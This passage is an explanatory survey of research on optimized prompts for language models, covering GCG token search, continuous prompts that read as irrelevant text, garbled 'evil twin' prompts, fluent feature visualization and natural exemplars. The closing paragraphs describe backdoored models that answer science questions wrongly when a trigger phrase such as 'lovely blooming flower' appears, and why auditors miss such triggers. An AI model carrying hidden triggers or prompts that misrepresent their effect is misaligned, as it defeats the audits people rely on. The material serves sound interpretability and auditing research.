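Most of the evidence so far comes from images, but the most capable AI models now work mainly with text. Researchers have optimized text for language models in much the same ways as images, often producing strings of word fragments, punctuation and stray code. This gibberish is harder to interpret than static in an image because searching for text is less reliable than searching for images.

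### Two ways to search for text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can only change a token by replacing it with another, such as "dog" with "cat". It can't try every combination, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ prompts of ten tokens.

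One approach is to swap tokens. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1. The gradient at each position in the list gives a rough estimate of how much swapping in the corresponding token would improve the score. GCG then runs the model on a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

GCG's estimate of how much a token replacement will help is rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, while replacing a token is a large one. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the 1,024 replacements the gradient ranked highest, useful ones were almost as common near the bottom as near the top, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Runs from the same starting prompt also ended far apart. GCG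 may therefore produce gibberish only because its search got stuck.

The other approach is to optimize the embeddings, which can change smoothly. This produces a *continuous prompt*, a sequence of vectors that goes in front of the model's input. Continuous prompts can make a model very good at a task, but their vectors don't correspond to words. The simplest way to read a continuous prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest.

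### Continuous prompts that read as something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether this translation can be trusted. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each task, they chose 62 irrelevant texts and trained continuous prompts $p$ to minimize

$$\ell(p) + \frac{\gamma}{L}\,\lVert p - e \rVert^2,$$

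where $\ell$ is the error on the task, $e$ contains the embeddings of an irrelevant text, $L$ is its number of tokens and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. That term keeps the prompt close to the irrelevant text.

The translated prompts matched the irrelevant texts almost word for word, with an average overlap of 94% or more on four tasks and 86% on the fifth. Accuracy fell by no more than 2.3% on average. One prompt read as a line of computer code for keeping a number within a range, yet the model rated film reviews about as well with it as with an unconstrained prompt. These prompts are readable, but their text doesn't describe what they make the model do. Prompts that Khashabi and colleagues steered towards a true description of the task performed no better than those they steered towards irrelevant text.

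This is possible because infinitely many vectors have the same closest token, and the model can respond to them differently. The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist near almost any text, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds them.

The closest tokens may also be a bad translation. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn continuous prompts into words, using thousands of prompts paired with descriptions of their tasks. On new classification tasks, its translations included 80% of the correct labels. For a prompt that sorted sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translation listed all five instruments but added a harp, a cello and a banjo. On a wider range of tasks, the translations used as prompts kept an average of 32% of the original prompts'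 performance.

Continuous prompts evidently contain readable information that the closest tokens don't show. But the extra instruments suggest that the translator also fills gaps with plausible guesses, as an image generator can add details that didn't come from the network under study.

### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for ordinary strings of tokens that have the same effect as a readable prompt $p^*$. They collected 100 responses to $p^*$ and looked for the string $p$ that made those responses most likely. This amounts to minimizing an estimate of

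$$d(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\big],$$

where $r$ is a response. The distance is 0 if both prompts lead to the same responses with the same probabilities.

The main experiment used 100 prompts and Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the same responses, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. In 92% of cases, a search that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess itself.

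Melamed and colleagues also tried a *fluency penalty*, which lowers the score of text that a language model rates as improbable and plays the same role as an image prior. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but they were closer to the original prompt than prompts found without the penalty in only 30% of comparisons.

The garbled strings worked on other models too. GPT-4 gave its top rating to 71% of Vicuna-7B's responses, 75% of Gemini Pro's and 62% of its own, but only 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Image metamers, by contrast, usually can't be recognized by other networks. A likely reason the strings transfer is that many still contain ordinary words from the original prompt, such as "stars" or "aerate soil".

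In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) worked out what individual tokens do by optimizing ten-token prompts to make a model produce an exact continuation, then removing or replacing one token at a time. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. The removable tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten places, much as some of the starting noise remains in a metamer. Of the other tokens, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and some were keywords with only a few substitutes, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to replace and usually led naturally into the continuation.

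The four researchers also looked at the prompts and continuations and marked the tokens that seemed important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, and the rest had 15. People can therefore partly read these prompts, although these four were experts who knew the continuations. Ordinary sentences also contained unnecessary text, since the team could remove an average of 61% of their tokens without changing the continuation.

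In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models get information from unreadable strings. They shuffled the words of a text, inserted special characters, and optimized the string until two 7-billion-parameter models could reconstruct the original. They then gave the strings to seven models and asked ordinary questions about the content. The five models not used in the optimization averaged 80% correct on facts about invented things, which they could not have memorized, compared with 98% for the original text and 54% for the shuffled words alone.

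The models clearly extracted meaning, but most of it probably came from words that survived from the original. Removing a token from the original usually had a larger effect inside Llama-3-8B than removing any other token. When Duan and colleagues barred the original tokens from the search, performance was much worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can recover meaning from scattered keywords than that they share a language people can't read.

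### Feature visualization in words

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, applied feature visualization to Pythia-12B. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, their score is

$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $f$ is the activation and the sum measures how improbable each token is given the ones before it. Because no single value of $\lambda$ suits every feature, their algorithm keeps eight prompts at once, each with a different penalty. The user gets a range from fluent prompts with weak activation to gibberish with strong activation.

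One search was for prompts that make "dog" the most likely next token without using that word. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" is fairly fluent, but another token was still more likely than "dog". With a weaker penalty on unnatural text, the search found a prompt that succeeded, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". The strongest prompt was a jumble of code fragments, though it also began with "canine".

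For a neuron in the tenth layer, the search found phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also found combinations such as "example f.ie.", which activated the neuron strongly but would rarely occur in ordinary text. The pattern was clear only at high activations, because many unrelated prompts produced weaker ones. A neuron in the third layer remained hard to interpret, although the optimized prompts activated it more strongly than any text in the dataset.

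Text can be predictable without meaning anything, so fluency is an unreliable measure of legibility. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) found that people's ratings of fluency correlated closely (0.94) with the probability measure used in the penalty. But when *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded predictability in prompts used to classify film reviews with DistilGPT2, a very small model, one resulting prompt was mostly the words "Site", "Manager" and "State" repeated. Accuracy for prompts of this length fell from 78% to 69%.

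Text can also be informative without being fluent. In one test, Graham and colleagues searched for text that would make a model more likely to describe a politician's healthcare plan as "rash". The search inserted a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which shows that the medical meaning of "rash" affected the prediction.

Cardoso and colleagues had three people, including one of the researchers, rate how easy it was to understand optimized prompts for 60 sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Adding a fluency penalty did not significantly improve the ratings. With plain GCG, prompts that activated the feature more strongly tended to be easier to understand (a correlation of 0.65). Ratings were significantly higher for ADAPT, a method that searches more widely before swapping tokens. In this model, then, gibberish seems to have come partly from a weak search. In image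 models, however, removing constraints on the search often raised activation while making the picture noisier.

The raters also saw a description of each feature and its natural exemplars, and they could give the top rating only if the prompt matched them. A prompt that revealed something new about the feature could therefore receive a lower rating for it.

### What changes with size

Four of these studies compared language models of different sizes. The clearest trend comes from Khashabi and colleagues, who repeated the film-review task with four versions of GPT-2. Making the prompt read as irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. Larger models therefore made it easier to find a prompt that performs the task but reads as irrelevant text. They also have longer embeddings, so prompts can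 differ in more ways that the closest tokens don't show. Every target text was readable, so the trend is about how faithful the translation is rather than how legible it is.

Melamed and colleagues optimized prompts on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The prompts transferred well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger. However, the transfer score is relative to how well a prompt works on the model it was optimized on, so a larger model's prompts could score well simply because the search had done poorly on that model.

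Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 60% of the prompts for Pythia-1.4B, 73% for Pythia-6.9B and 86% for Pythia-12B. Prompts for larger models might contain more useless tokens, but the increase could also come from shorter continuations, which probably need fewer prompt tokens. The continuations averaged 9.4, 8.4 and 7.9 tokens, respectively. In the OLMo family, the share of prompts that could be shortened was 60% for both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model.

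Duan and colleagues' results include two sizes of Llama 3. The table shows the percentage of questions each answered correctly.

| Text given to the model | Invented facts, 8B | Invented facts, 70B | Simple maths, 8B | Simple maths, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 97% | 58% | 100% |
| Shuffled words with symbols | 29% | 73% | 18% | 38% |
| Optimized string | 63% | 93% | 50% | 75% |

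The larger model did better with the optimized strings, but also with shuffled words, so it may just be better at handling disordered text. That could make optimized text less legible, because if more garbled versions of a sentence have the same effect as the original, a search without a fluency penalty is more likely to find one. Duan and colleagues did not test this, because they optimized the strings on two other models.

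None of these studies varied a model's size while measuring whether people could read the text optimized for it, so they don't show whether such text becomes more or less legible as language models grow. Where people did judge optimized text, it had been optimized for a single model, such as Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-6.9B, both far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Natural exemplars and interventions

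Researchers who study large language models mostly don't use optimized text. Instead, they often collect natural examples for the features of a sparse autoencoder, as the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes. Another language model can then describe each feature from its examples.

The descriptions need testing too. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model uses a feature's description to predict how strongly the feature responds to a range of documents. Under a separate instruction, a model tries to rewrite a document so that only the described feature disappears. The rewrite is close to a counterfactual, but the change starts from a concept that people can name.

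One reason to prefer exemplars is that they take less compute. A single pass through a dataset can find exemplars for thousands of features, while every optimized prompt needs its own search. Cardoso and colleagues' searches took about 80 seconds per feature, so covering one dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 15 days on a single processor.

Exemplars also avoid unnatural inputs, but they show only which texts accompany a feature, not what the feature does. To find that out, researchers change the activations while the model runs. If a feature has direction $v$ and current strength $a$, they can replace the activations $h$ with

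$$h' = h + (c-a)\,v,$$

which sets its strength to $c$. If the feature really represents French, raising $c$ should make French words more likely in the output. The input can be an ordinary sentence, though the new activations may be unlike any that real text produces. Interventions can therefore bring back the problem of unnatural inputs inside the model.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that simple classifiers could distinguish optimized gibberish prompts from natural ones using only a few activations, across 17 open models and a small one of their own. The researchers then set the activations most useful for this distinction to zero. In most layers, this affected the model's predictions about as much for natural prompts as for optimized ones. These activations therefore don't seem to form a separate route that only gibberish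 uses. However, zero may be an unusual value for them, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

The main weakness of exemplars is that they can't show behaviour that nothing in the dataset triggers. Thompson and colleagues compared their prompts with the strongest exemplars from 500 million tokens of text. If a trigger occurs once in every billion tokens on average, a dataset of that size has about a 39% chance of containing it. If it occurs once in every ten billion, the chance is about 5%. Thompson and colleagues found that the misspelling "exmaple" activates their "example" neuron, and noted that finding it in a dataset would take a very large search. Cardoso and colleagues add that the searched datasets are usually smaller than the model's training data.

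Rare triggers matter most when someone hides them on purpose. Graham and colleagues' benchmark includes models trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a phrase such as "lovely blooming flower" appears. An auditor who looks only at exemplars could easily miss the trigger, and an intervention helps only if the auditor already suspects the right feature. Optimized text could in principle uncover the phrase, but Graham and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't yet provide enough fluency and control for practical safety work.
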